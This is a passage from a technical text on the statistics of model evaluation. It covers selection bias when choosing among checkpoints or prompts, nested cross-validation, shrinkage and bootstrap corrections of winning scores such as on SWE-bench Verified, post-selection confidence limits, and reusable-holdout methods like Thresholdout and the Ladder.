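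The developer needs to set a rule for handling faulty items and crashed runs before seeing any held-out results, and apply it to both policies. Otherwise, the developer may be tempted to investigate only the new policy's failures and excuse the ones that look undeserved.

### Cross-validation when items are scarce

A developer with only 100 items may not be able to spare any for a separate held-out set. Cross-validation uses each item for both training and testing, though never in the same round. In five-fold cross-validation, the developer divides the items into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been used for testing.

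Cross-validation helps when the policy is built from the items, such as a classifier trained on them or a prompt that includes some of them as worked examples. It doesn't correct the bias from choosing among 20 checkpoints trained on other data. Each checkpoint's cross-validated score is its average over all the items, and the highest of the 20 averages has the usual upward bias.

The bias also returns if the developer uses cross-validated scores to choose settings and then reports the best score. Varma and Simon (2006) demonstrated this in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, using simulated genetic data. Each data set had 40 samples and 6,000 features, with no real difference between the two classes, so no classifier could do better than a 50% error rate. For each of two kinds of classifier, they chose the settings with the lowest cross-validated error.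 That error averaged 37.8% for one kind and 41.7% for the other. In more than a fifth of the data sets, it was over 20 points too low.

Nested cross-validation removes this bias by treating the tuning as part of the training. In each outer round, the developer sets aside one part of the data, runs the whole tuning process on the rest, including an inner cross-validation, and scores the resulting policy once on the part set aside. *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (2017) describes this as ordinary cross-validation of a learning method that includes its own tuning. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends it for small data sets, where a separate test set is not feasible.

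In Varma and Simon's simulations, the nested estimates were slightly pessimistic. The estimated error was 54.2% for the first classifier, whose true error was 50%, and 35.3% for the second, whose true error was 32.0%. Varma and Simon attribute both gaps to training on 39 samples instead of 40. That is plausible for the second classifier, because its data had a real difference between the classes. The first classifier's data had none, so an extra sample could not have helped. Its gap more likely arose because leaving out one sample makes that sample's class the smaller of the two in the training data, which biases the classifier towards the other class.

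Tuning even once on the full data before dividing it brings some of the bias back. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, compared this shortcut with tuning afresh in every fold, using one type of classifier on 13 benchmark data sets. The shortcut gave a lower error estimate on all 13, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points. On some data sets the gap, though small, exceeded the typical difference between competing algorithms.

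Cawley and Talbot also examined a shortcut then common in published work. Researchers tuned a classifier on the first five of 100 random divisions of a data set, then used the median settings for all 100. This made one classifier look significantly better than two others that were tested properly, although all three performed about equally well when tuned separately for each division. The bias persisted in a simulation where the tuning used no test data. Median settings vary less than those a user would get by tuning once, so researchers who took the shortcut were testing a better procedure than the one a user would run.

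Nested cross-validation takes a lot of computation. With five outer parts, three inner parts and 20 settings, the inner searches alone require 300 training runs (*RobustModelMaker*, 2026). Nesting may also be unnecessary if the aim is only to choose. Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, tested 12 algorithms on 115 data sets. Plain cross-validation still gave biased scores, but it generally led to an algorithm about as good as the one nested cross-validation picked, provided that the algorithms had few settings to tune.

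The bias may also be small when there is little to tune. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a study of how language models represent whether an answer is correct, reports a score of 0.905 with nested cross-validation and 0.910 without it for one model, where 0.5 is chance. For another model, the nested score was higher. But this is a weak test of selection bias, because the ordinary scores used one fixed setting instead of the best of the ten tried.

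### The value of one policy and the value of the search

Nested cross-validation does not measure the value of the policy that the developer will deploy. Each outer round produces a different policy, and the final one usually comes from tuning again on all the data. What the method estimates is the average true value of the policies that the whole process would produce, perhaps slightly lowered by the smaller training sets. For a search with budget $B$, Zhang and colleagues define this average, in slightly different notation, as

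$$\theta(B) = \mathbb{E}\left[v_{\hat a(B)}\right],$$

where $\hat a(B)$ is the policy the search returns. The average covers both the development items the search might have received and its own random choices.

Suppose a prompt search returns a prompt with a true score of 72% half the time and one with a true score of 66% the other half. The average is 69%, but the developer is deciding whether to release one particular prompt, and that decision depends on the prompt's own true score. A held-out check can show whether that score is nearer to 72% or 66%. The average matters to someone who is comparing two prompt optimisers or plans to rerun the search for every new customer.

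### SIREN: repeated splits with a soft choice

Zhang and colleagues propose a method called SIREN for a developer who has finished searching and has a shortlist of, say, ten prompts. The method requires items that the search has not used, so it does not work on a test set that the search has already fitted.

The developer freezes the shortlist and splits the pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half. Each prompt's score on the scoring half, $s_k$, determines its weight:

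$$q_k = \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_\ell e^{s_\ell/\tau}}.$$

The result for that split is the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the held-out half. The developer repeats this over ten random splits and averages the results. The final figure estimates the performance of a rule that deploys one prompt at random, with better-scoring prompts more likely to be chosen. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the rule favours them.

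Averaging over several splits makes the result depend less on how any one split happens to divide the items. In a simulation with 500 items, five splits gave an interval 22% narrower than one split, and going from five to ten narrowed it by only another 4%. The splits reuse the same items, so a standard error that treats them as independent tests would be wrong.

Instead, the method works out how much each item contributes to the final figure. An item can affect the result directly when it is in the held-out half, and indirectly, by changing the weights, when it is in the scoring half. Let $\psi_i$ be the combined contribution of item $i$ over all the splits, $\bar\psi$ the average contribution and $M$ the number of items. The method draws an independent standard normal number $\zeta_i$ for each item and computes

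$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\zeta_i(\psi_i-\bar\psi).$$

Repeating this 2,000 times shows how much the estimate would vary with a different pool of items, without running any model again. Each item keeps the same random number for every system tested, so comparisons between systems still benefit from using the same items.

Soft selection is meant to make these intervals reliable. If the rule always picked the top scorer (hard selection), a few items could change which prompt was chosen, and the interval calculation would not account for that change. Zhang and colleagues simulated this with two prompts and 500 items. With hard selection, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 89.8% of the time in the worst case, when the prompts' pass rates were roughly four points apart. With soft selection, coverage stayed between 93.7% and 96.0% at every gap tested. Hard selection did better when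 the prompts were identical, because either choice was then equally good, and when one prompt was clearly superior.

They then tested the method on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, using 11 open-weight models, two prompt-search methods and four search budgets. The searches used 100 development questions, and the evaluation pools had 1,251 mathematics questions and 1,101 law questions. In the four combinations of subject and search method, the highest score on the shortlist exceeded the reference value by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points. SIREN's estimates were within 0.2 points of the reference value.

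That reference value, however, is the performance of the soft rule, which barely favours better prompts at the temperature of 1 used in these tests. If one prompt scores 70% and nine others score 60%, the best prompt gets a weight of 10.9%, compared with 10% for a random pick, and the rule's expected score is 61.1%. If a developer deployed the best prompt and correctly reported 70%, that figure would appear to be nearly nine points too high.

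Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gap mixes estimation error with a difference between deployment rules. When they compared each method with the target for its own rule, the highest score was off by an average of 0.22 points and SIREN by 0.24. Each method was also right about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in 165 of 176 cases. Against the soft reference, for law questions with random search, the highest score had been right in only 15 of 44 cases and SIREN in 42.

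The 0.22 figure probably understates the optimiser's curse. The reanalysis treated the recorded results as the whole population of questions, so a prompt that did well on those questions by luck counted as truly better. The simulation with 50 equally good candidates is a fairer comparison, because hard and soft selection have the same true value in it. SIREN's intervals contained that value 94.4% of the time, compared with 49.3% for ordinary intervals around the highest score.

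An ordinary held-out check is more direct for a developer who will deploy a single prompt, because it measures that prompt. SIREN is better suited to comparing systems or search budgets under a common rule, though it does not measure the average value of the whole search either. To examine the difference between SIREN's value and that average, Zhang and colleagues ran one search ten times, using five development samples with two random seeds for each. The soft rule's value for one completed search was 0.47 points below the average value of the prompts returned by the ten searches. The 95% interval ran from 2.98 points below to 1.89 above, which was too wide to show that the two values agreed within the one-point margin set in advance.

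## Correcting the winning score or changing the choice when no fresh items are left

A developer who has used every item for selection can't run a held-out check, and neither can someone reading a public leaderboard. Both can still use the recorded results to estimate how much of the winning score is luck, and they can ask whether a different selection rule would have led to a better choice.

### Pulling scores towards the group average

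Smith and Winkler's own remedy in *The optimizer's curse* is Bayesian. The decision-maker starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the options' true values, updates it with the estimates, and picks the option with the highest expected value after the update. If the true values and the noise are both normally distributed, this pulls each score towards the group average $\bar v$:

$$\tilde v_j = \bar v + \frac{u^2}{u^2 + s_j^2}\,(\hat v_j - \bar v).$$

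Here $u$ is the standard deviation of the true values, and $s_j$ is the standard deviation of the noise specific to candidate $j$'s score. In the checkpoint example, $u$ is about 1.2 points and $s_j$ is 0.92 points, so the fraction is 0.63. If the 20 scores average 70.2% and the winner scored 73%, its corrected score is 72.0%.

If the prior is right, the corrected score has no optimiser's curse. It is the expected true value given all the scores, so it is correct on average whichever checkpoint the developer uses those scores to pick. A raw score is correct on average for a given true value, but not after the developer has picked the checkpoint for its high score. The correction does not remove luck that the checkpoints share, because easy items raise the group average too.

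The correction leaves the ranking unchanged when every candidate has the same noise and the same prior, because it multiplies every distance from the average by the same fraction. Unequal noise can change the order. Suppose one checkpoint ran on only 125 of the items and beat the group's average on them by 3.8 points, while the best checkpoint that ran on all 500 beat the average by 2.8. The first score has twice as much noise, so the correction multiplies its lead by only 0.30. That leaves it 1.1 points above the average, compared with 1.8 for the checkpoint that ran on all 500.

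A reader's comment on Luke Muehlhauser's post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins. One box has an accurate label of 50. The labels on the other nine are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest is 60. These nine labels vary hardly more than they would from the dice alone, so shrinkage reduces the 60 to about 49 and the accurately labelled box becomes the better choice. Each of the other nine boxes actually held 45 coins.

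Different priors can also change the ranking of prompts. Suppose hand-written prompts average 70% and machine-written ones 66%, and each prompt keeps 0.63 of the gap between its score and its group's average. A score of 73% then shrinks to 71.9% for a hand-written prompt and 70.4% for a machine-written one.

### Where the prior comes from

The winner's corrected score depends on the prior. It would be 70.8% with $u$ set to 0.5 points instead of 1.2, and 72.8% with $u$ set to 3. In Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), a former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell objects that people comparing charitable causes rarely have the data to justify a prior, and that "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution". The analyst accepts that the Bayesian method may work very well for organisations with plenty of past estimates and precise measurements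 of the outcomes.

In a forum discussion of *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), one critic replied that any particular prior is also hard to attack, and that the correction changes the ranking of options only when some are better understood than others. That is a fair defence of the ranking, but it doesn't help a developer who has to report a score.

Empirical Bayes methods estimate the prior from the scores, which is how the example got its $u$ of 1.2 points. But twenty scores give only a rough estimate of the spread. A 95% interval for the scores' standard deviation runs from about 1.1 to 2.2 points, so the winner's corrected score could be anywhere from 71.2% to 72.5%.

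The normal shape is another assumption. Geneticists, who estimate the effects of very many DNA variants at once, can avoid it with Tweedie's formula, which *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse* explains. In the present notation, with equal noise $s$, the expected true value of a candidate that scored $x$ is

$$x + s^2\,\frac{d}{dx}\log f(x),$$

where $f$ is the density of the observed scores. The prior does not appear in the formula. But the developer has to estimate the slope of $f$ at the winning score, and in a list of 20 there is only one score there.

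*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) keeps the normal prior but gives each experiment its own shrinkage factor. This would suit a list in which one checkpoint came from a much better training recipe, because ordinary shrinkage would treat that checkpoint's lead like any other and could reduce it too much.

Shrinking a score before reporting it differs from using shrinkage to decide what to keep. Hu and Tang found no benefit from the latter in their complete self-rewriting loops.

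### Resampling the items

The bootstrap estimates the overstatement without a prior. In its ordinary form, the developer draws $N$ items at random, with replacement, from the $N$ in the selection set, so some items repeat and others are left out. The developer then finds the top-scoring candidate on this resample and records how far its score there exceeds its score on the full set. The average excess over many resamples is the estimate.

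When candidates are tied, the ordinary bootstrap underestimates how much the winning score is overstated. Suppose two equally good checkpoints disagree on 8.4% of 500 items. Their scores will typically differ by about a point by chance. The bootstrap draws every resample from the same 500 items, on which one checkpoint is ahead overall, so it treats that chance lead as a real difference. As a result, chance decides the winner in too few resamples. On average the bootstrap estimates an overstatement of 0.37 points, when the correct figure is 0.52. A larger test set does not fix this, because the chance lead and the resampling noise shrink together.

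Xu and colleagues use resamples of fewer than $N$ items. This makes the resampling noise larger while the chance lead stays the same, so tied candidates behave more like tied candidates. The procedure has five steps:

1. Set the resample size $m$ to $N^{0.9}$, rounded down. For 500 items this is 268.
2. Draw $m$ items with replacement, keeping every candidate's result on each item drawn.
3. Find the top scorer on the resample, and subtract its score on the full set from its score on the resample.
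4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by $\sqrt{m/N}$, which is 0.73 here, to convert it from the noise level of 268 items to that of 500. Subtract the result from the winning score.

In symbols, with $w_r$ for the winner on resample $r$ and $B$ for the number of resamples, the correction is

$$\hat b = \sqrt{\frac{m}{N}}\;\frac{1}{B}\sum_{r=1}^{B}\left(\hat v^{(r)}_{w_r} - \hat v_{w_r}\right).$$

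For the two tied checkpoints it averages 0.42 points, which is closer to 0.52 but still too low. Xu and colleagues prove that when candidates fall into exactly tied groups, the remaining bias becomes negligible compared with $1/\sqrt{N}$, provided that $m$ grows with $N$ but ever more slowly. Resampling whole items preserves the correlation between candidates, so the developer does not have to estimate it. In *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman mentions a related remedy, the parametric bootstrap, which simulates new results from a fitted model instead of resampling the old ones.

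### SWE-bench Verified and other leaderboards

Xu and colleagues publish the corrected scores in a report format called RULER, together with a range of plausible ranks for each model. On a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, two of the 173 models tied for the lead at 79.2%, and the correction lowers both to 78.3%. During 2025 the top score on this leaderboard rose 13 times, and seven of those rises were smaller than the 0.9-point correction.

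The order at the top is also uncertain. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third-placed model in 26.4%. RULER groups models into a tier when their rank ranges, each covering 80% of the resamples, share at least one rank. The top tier has 13 models, but this number depends heavily on the settings. It rises to 29 with 99% ranges and falls to four when the resampling keeps all tasks from the same code repository together. Resampling by repository hardly changes the score correction.

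To check the correction, Xu and colleagues split the tasks of each of 14 benchmarks into random halves 200 times. Each time, they picked the top model on one half, corrected its score using only that half, and compared the corrected score with the model's score on the other half. Averaged over the benchmarks, the correction reduced the size of the mean error from 2.38 points to 0.73. On SWE-bench Verified, it reduced the error from 1.96 points to 0.18.

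The correction was much less reliable on the smallest benchmarks. On one set of 50 instruction-following tasks (25 in each half), the winning score was 7.8 points too high and the correction removed only 4.6. On 50 airline customer-service tasks, the winning score was 4.4 points too high and the correction removed 5.9.

A simulation modelled on SWE-bench Verified, with known true values, compared several corrections of the winning score. The typical error in the table is the root-mean-square error, and all figures are in points.

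| Correction | Average error left | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| Empirical Bayes | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Smaller resamples (RULER) | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Repeated half-splits | 0.06 | 1.64 |

The half-split method is simple: it takes the average drop in score from one half to the other and divides it by $\sqrt 2$, because the full set has twice as many items. It nearly removed the bias, though its corrections varied more from one simulated benchmark to the next. Even the best method left a typical error of 1.55 points, because these methods correct an average and leave most of the luck in a single test set.

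Empirical Bayes did badly here, probably because it fitted one distribution to all 173 models. Most scored far below the leaders, so the estimated spread of true scores was very wide and the method took only 0.3 points off the winning score. Shrinkage should work better on 20 checkpoints from one run, where the group average is a better guide to each checkpoint's true score.

No general rule with guarantees exists for choosing the exponent that sets the resample size, so the choice is a matter of judgement. Xu and colleagues fixed it at 0.9 before looking at the results. With an exponent of 0.4, the correction for first place on SWE-bench Verified would be 1.9 points instead of 1.1. The tied leaders each get a correction of 0.9 points, the average of the corrections for first and second place. Small resamples are more accurate when many candidates are nearly tied, but they overcorrect when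 one is clearly ahead. For two simulated models 10 points apart, the true overstatement was about 0.01 points, but the correction averaged 0.18 points with an exponent of 0.9 and 0.82 with 0.6.

The developer also needs the item-by-item results of every candidate, including the rejected ones. Someone who has only a table of average scores can't use this method.

### A formula for continuous settings

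When a developer tunes continuous settings, such as the weights given to several graders, there is no list to rank again. The *Optimizer's Information Criterion* of Iyengar, Lam and Wang corrects the sample average directly. Let $h(\theta;\xi)$ be the cost of settings $\theta$ on item $\xi$, and let $\hat\theta$ be the settings fitted to $n$ items. The corrected cost is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n h(\hat\theta;\xi_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla_\theta h(\hat\theta;\xi_i)^{\top}\,\widehat{IF}(\xi_i).$$

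The first term is the average cost on the sample. In the second term, the influence function $\widehat{IF}(\xi_i)$ measures how much item $i$ shifted the fitted settings, and the gradient measures how the cost of that item changes with the settings. Their product measures how much including the item in the sample changed its cost. When the developer chooses the settings to minimise the sample cost, the product is negative on average, so subtracting it raises the estimate.

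Suppose the developer adds a constant to an automatic grader's marks, chosen to minimise the average squared difference from human marks on 100 items. If the differences have a variance of 1, the average squared difference after the adjustment will be about 0.99 on those items and 1.01 on new ones. The formula corrects for this gap by adding 0.02 to the first figure.

If the cost is the negative log-likelihood of a statistical model, the formula reduces to the Akaike Information Criterion, a standard tool for comparing models. For large $n$ it gives nearly the same answer as leave-one-out cross-validation, but it needs only the original fit, while cross-validation needs 100 more. Like cross-validation, it estimates the average performance of the fitting procedure over possible samples.

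The method requires the expected cost to change smoothly with the settings, and the fitted settings to converge to one limit as the sample grows. The bias then shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, faster than it does for tied candidates. The formula does not apply to a list of 20 checkpoints, because there is no gradient between one checkpoint and the next. It also fails for a decision threshold scored by passes and failures. The score on an item jumps when the threshold crosses that item and is flat everywhere else, so the computed gradient and the correction would both be zero.

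Gupta and co-authors developed another debiasing method that estimates how fast the optimised sample value rises as the data become noisier. A version of it works for a fixed list of checkpoints with roughly normal errors. The developer adds enough simulated noise to make the error specific to each score 10% larger. If this raises the top score by 0.17 points on average, the overstatement is about ten times that, or 1.7 points. The developer has to know the noise level to do this.

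Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, point out that correcting the winning score fixes the estimate but does not help find a better policy if the chosen one is ineffective.

### Confidence limits that allow for the selection

A developer who has to show that a policy exceeds some level needs a lower confidence limit. The simplest valid limit holds for all 20 candidates at once, and therefore for whichever one wins. Dividing the 5% error probability by 20 gives such a limit, which is 2.81 standard errors below the score instead of 1.64. For the checkpoint that scored 73% on 500 items, the limit is 67.4%, compared with 69.7% for an ordinary limit that ignores the selection. Taking the correlation of 0.8 into account raises the simultaneous limit to about 68.3%.

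This approach corrects for all 19 rivals, even if most of them had no real chance of winning. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey proposed an alternative in *Inference on Winners* (2024). *Valuing Winners* (2026) explains that they use the distribution of the winner's score given that it won. Their method also gives a median-unbiased corrected score, which is too high as often as it is too low.

For independent scores, *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) gives a simple form of the conditional method. For a possible true value $T$, let $p_1$ be the probability that a policy with that true value would score at least as high as the winner did, and $p_2$ the probability that it would score at least as high as the runner-up did. The conditional method rules out $T$ if $p_1 < 0.05\,p_2$, while the simultaneous method with 20 candidates rules it out if $p_1 < 0.05/20$. The conditional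 limit is therefore tighter when the runner-up is well behind.

The table applies both methods to a winner that scored 73% among 20 candidates with independent scores and standard errors of two points.

| Lead over the runner-up (points) | Median-unbiased score (%) | Conditional lower limit (%) | Simultaneous lower limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 73.0 | 69.5 | 67.4 |
| 2.0 | 72.4 | 66.6 | 67.4 |
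| 0.2 | 59.3 | 13 | 67.4 |

With a five-point lead, the conditional limit is almost as high as one that ignores the selection. With a lead of 0.2 points, which is one item in 500, it falls to 13%, because conditioning on the candidate having won leaves almost no information in the score. *Post-Selection Inference for Partially Identified Parameters* (2024) describes the same problem for a winner that barely beats the runner-up. Leads of one or two items are common among adjacent checkpoints, so the purely conditional limit is unsuitable for them.

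Andrews and co-authors therefore also propose a hybrid. It begins with simultaneous intervals for all the candidates, then applies the conditional method on the assumption that the winner's true value lies inside its interval, which prevents the collapse. According to *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024), the stated 95% then holds on average over all possible winners but no longer for each one separately. That is usually enough for a developer who only wants the reported limit to be right 95% of the time. In the same paper's simulations, hybrid intervals were narrower on average than those from a refined simultaneous method in every setting.

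*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) notes that the hybrid still relies on normally distributed scores with covariances that the developer knows or can estimate. The paper's own method also gives usefully tight intervals for candidates that nearly won. Long lists and exact ties make the conditional calculation harder. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) points out that simultaneous intervals handle ties naturally, because the analyst can report one for each tied winner.

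A developer who plans ahead can randomise the choice slightly, as SIREN's soft selection does. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, add random noise to the selection step. They report choices nearly as good as the ordinary top scorers, with shorter intervals than existing methods. One application they give is to the abilities of top-ranked models on leaderboards. The randomness has to be part of the original choice, so this does not help with a winner already picked by its raw score.

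### Whether another rule would choose better

Optimisation researchers have looked for rules that do better on new data than picking the top score, which is the natural choice when all the candidates ran on the same items. One such rule, robust SAA, computes each candidate's worst average over all the distributions of items that are statistically compatible with the sample, and picks the candidate whose worst average is highest. This favours candidates with steady results. Suppose policy A earns an average of £10 per task over 100 tasks, with a standard deviation of £20, and policy B earns £9.50 with a standard deviation of £5. Subtracting 1.64 standard errors as a rough worst case leaves £6.70 for A and £8.70 for B, so the robust rule picks B.

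With pass/fail items, the robust rule doesn't change the choice in the checkpoint example. The variance of a pass/fail result depends only on the pass rate, so the candidate with the highest pass rate also has the highest worst-case score. A robust rule that only reweights the observed items also cannot protect against a rare disaster that is missing from the sample.

Pessimism does not reliably improve the choice in other problems either. Gotoh, Kim and Lim note in *A Data-Driven Approach to Beating SAA Out of Sample* that robust solutions sometimes earn a higher expected reward on new data than SAA, but with no guarantee. They prove that a developer can always beat SAA by also considering optimistic models, which plan for the best case. SAA can be pictured as the midpoint of a scale from pessimism to optimism. Unless the midpoint is the best setting, a small move in one direction improves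 on SAA.

It is difficult to know which way to turn the dial. Gotoh and co-authors warn that calibrating it may be hard with limited data, which is all a developer with no fresh items has. Optimistic solutions are also more sensitive to errors in the model.

In 2021, Henry Lam proved that, under smoothness conditions, no data-driven method improves on sample average approximation (SAA) in the leading term of the optimality gap as the sample grows. The result covers robust, regularised and Bayesian methods, and it accounts for both the average gap and its variability. It is compatible with the gains from tuning such methods, because those gains can be real in a finite sample and still vanish faster than the leading term. A developer with a good prior, or with candidates tested on different numbers of items, can still gain from shrinkage at realistic sample sizes.

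Inference-aware policy optimisation changes the goal instead. A policy with the highest predicted value may fail the significance test it has to pass later, so Bastani and colleagues look for policies that trade off the expected improvement against the expected z-score, which is the improvement divided by its standard error.

Bastani and colleagues assume that past data come from a known random policy. Suppose a company has sent each customer request to one of two models at random and logged the results. It can estimate how a new routing rule would perform by giving more weight to the logged requests that the rule would have sent to the same model. The further the new rule departs from the old one, the fewer logged results are useful and the noisier the estimate becomes. Bastani and colleagues prove that the policy with the highest expected z-score stays close to the old policy, keeps some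 randomness in its assignments, and makes a small improvement with high confidence. Any further gain in expected value would lower statistical significance.

A similar trade-off arises with checkpoints. Suppose candidate A is truly two points better than the current checkpoint and gets a different result from it on 8.4% of items, while candidate B is three points better and differs on 42%. On 1,000 held-out items, A has a 71% chance of passing a one-sided 5% test and B only 43%. Choosing A gives up one point of performance for a better chance of passing the test. The method still needs fresh results, since Bastani and colleagues evaluate the policy on outcomes that were not used in the optimisation.

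### Corrections after an adaptive search

Most of these corrections assume a fixed list of candidates, so they fail when a search writes new ones in response to scores. RULER keeps the same candidates in every resample, but with different items GEPA would have kept different prompts and written different successors. To capture that, the developer would have to rerun the whole search on every resample. Xu and colleagues say their correction does not cover bias from adaptive submissions. The conditional intervals require an exact description of the event that led to the winner's selection, which nobody can write down for 20 rounds of prompt rewriting.

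The *Optimizer's Information Criterion* accounts for one kind of adaptation, fitting continuous settings to the items, because the influence function tracks it. It does not account for a developer using the corrected cost to decide what to fit next.

Shrinkage still works in principle, because Bayes' rule gives the same answer regardless of why the developer tested a candidate. In practice, the statistical model would have to account for how much of a prompt's luck on these items carries over to the prompts written from it. The simple version treats every prompt as an independent draw, but GEPA's prompts are not independent.

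The simultaneous limit survives if $K$ counts every candidate that the search could have produced. Using Hoeffding's inequality, which is safer than the normal approximation for such small error probabilities, the limit is

$$\hat v_w - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/0.05)}{2n}}.$$

The deduction is 7.7 points for 20 fixed checkpoints and 500 items. It rises to 18.8 points for the 95 trillion instructions that one of Hu and Tang's loops could have scored, so a winning score of 73% shows only that the true value is above about 54%. The deduction is more than 100 points for a free search over prompts of 100 tokens.

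## Using the same held-out set more than once

A held-out score is unbiased because the held-out items had no influence on the policy. Once the developer acts on that score, later scores on the same items are no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. Suppose the winning checkpoint passes 70% of the 1,000 held-out items, and the developer rewrites its system prompt and runs the same items again. The score rises to 71.5%, so the developer keeps the new prompt. After ten such rounds, the developer has used the held-out items to choose which prompts to keep and which ideas to pursue, so the items are now a selection set. This practice is called adaptive reuse, which means using scores from a test set to decide which candidates to create next, then scoring those candidates on the same set.

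### How random guesses can look accurate

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that shows reusing a held-out set can be much worse than choosing from a fixed list. Suppose the 1,000 items are yes/no questions and each candidate answers them by a random rule, such as a hash of the question's text, so its true value is 50%. The attacker scores 1,000 of these candidates, discards those that score below 50%, and builds a new policy that answers each question by majority vote of the rest.

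Each surviving candidate is right on about 51.3% of these items. A vote among 500 of them combines their small advantages, so the new policy scores about 71% on the same items, though it is still right half the time on new questions. With $k$ guesses and $n$ items, its average score on the reused set is about $\Phi(0.56\sqrt{k/n})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Random guesses scored | Best single guess (%) | Majority vote (%) | True value of either (%) |
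|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54.0 | 57.1 | 50 |
| 500 | 54.8 | 65.5 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 55.1 | 71.4 | 50 |

The majority vote adds only one candidate, so a developer who applied the formula for a fixed list, with $K$ equal to 1,001, would expect an overstatement of about 5 points, not 21.

An analyst can overfit a held-out set without intending to. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 variables unrelated to the label. The analyst kept only variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, which looks like a sensible precaution, and combined the 500 most strongly correlated into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the held-out set, though no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

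### Why the fixed-sample theorems do not cover this

The sample average approximation (SAA) theorems assume that the list of candidates is fixed before the evaluation items are drawn. Each candidate's score is then correct on average over possible draws. This guarantee doesn't apply to the majority-vote policy, because a different draw would have produced a different policy.

As with the sample-size bounds, $K$ now has to count every candidate that any sequence of scores could have led to, and that number depends on how much the developer sees. With $n$ items, an exact score can take $n+1$ values, so after $k-1$ scores there are up to $(n+1)^{k-1}$ possibilities for the next candidate. A pass/fail answer can take only two values. For every candidate's score to be within $\epsilon$ of its true value with probability $1-\alpha$, Hoeffding's inequality requires

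$$n \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2K}{\alpha}.$$

The table applies this to 20 looks at one held-out set, with a tolerance of five points and 95% confidence.

| What the developer sees after each look | Candidates that could arise | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until the end (fixed list) | 20 | 1,340 |
| Pass or fail, stopping at the third failure | 1,350 | 2,180 |
| Pass or fail | about 1 million | 3,510 |
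| The exact score | about $10^{88}$ | 41,100 |

Giving each of the 20 candidates its own fresh set would take about 26,700 items in total. Under this guarantee, reusing one set takes more items than that if it returns exact scores, but about an eighth of that total if it returns only pass/fail answers. Most searches overfit the set far less than these worst-case bounds allow.

### The reusable holdout

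Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm called Thresholdout, which mediates the developer's access to the held-out set. When a developer is choosing prompts, the selection set can serve as the training data.

1. Set a threshold $T$, such as four points, a noise level and a budget $B$. Add random noise to the threshold.
2. For each candidate, compute its average score on the training data and on the held-out set.
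3. If the two differ by less than the noisy threshold, return the training score. The developer learns only that the two roughly agree.
4. Otherwise return the held-out score with noise added, reduce the budget by one and draw new noise for the threshold.
5. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

Adding noise is a technique from differential privacy, a set of methods for releasing statistics that barely depend on any one record. If no single item has much influence on the answers, the developer cannot fit a policy to the items by studying those answers. The number of candidates can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few of them overfit the training data.

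The theorem requires about 4.5 million held-out items for 20 candidates, a tolerance of five points, 95% confidence and a budget of one. Even with that many items, the guarantee no longer holds once a single candidate's training score is wrong by more than half the tolerance. The theorem requires fewer items than a fresh set per candidate only when there are more than about 3,000 candidates for each unit of budget. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the theorem's constants for direct use. In their simulation with 10,000 held-out items, a threshold of four points and much less noise than the proof requires stopped the overfitting.

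On smaller sets, it is hard to choose a threshold that works well. In the checkpoint example, the winner scored 73% on 500 selection items and 70% on 1,000 held-out items. With a four-point threshold, the method would usually return the 73%, so the developer would not learn that the score had dropped by three points. Yet even a candidate that nobody had selected would show a gap of more than four points by chance about one time in nine, and this would use up budget.

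### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for public competitions, where entrants submit repeatedly and care mostly about their best score. If a new submission beats the best reported score by more than a step size $\eta$, set by the organiser, the Ladder reports the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise it repeats the old best. With the Ladder in place, nearly all the random guesses in the attack would get the same reply, so the attacker could not tell which to keep.

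The reported score can rise only about $1/\eta$ times, which limits the number of histories an entrant can see. If $R_t$ is the reported best after $t$ submissions, the theorem (turned round for scores) is

$$P\left(\left|\max_{i\le t} v_i - R_t\right| > \epsilon+\eta\right) \le \exp\left(-2\epsilon^2 n + \left(\tfrac{1}{\eta}+2\right)\ln\tfrac{4t}{\eta} + 1\right).$$

For 20 submissions and a total error of five points, the Ladder needs about 238,000 items, many more than separate fresh sets would. That number grows slowly, to about 350,000 for 1,000 submissions, compared with 2.1 million for separate sets. The Ladder needs fewer items than separate sets once there are more than about 170 submissions.

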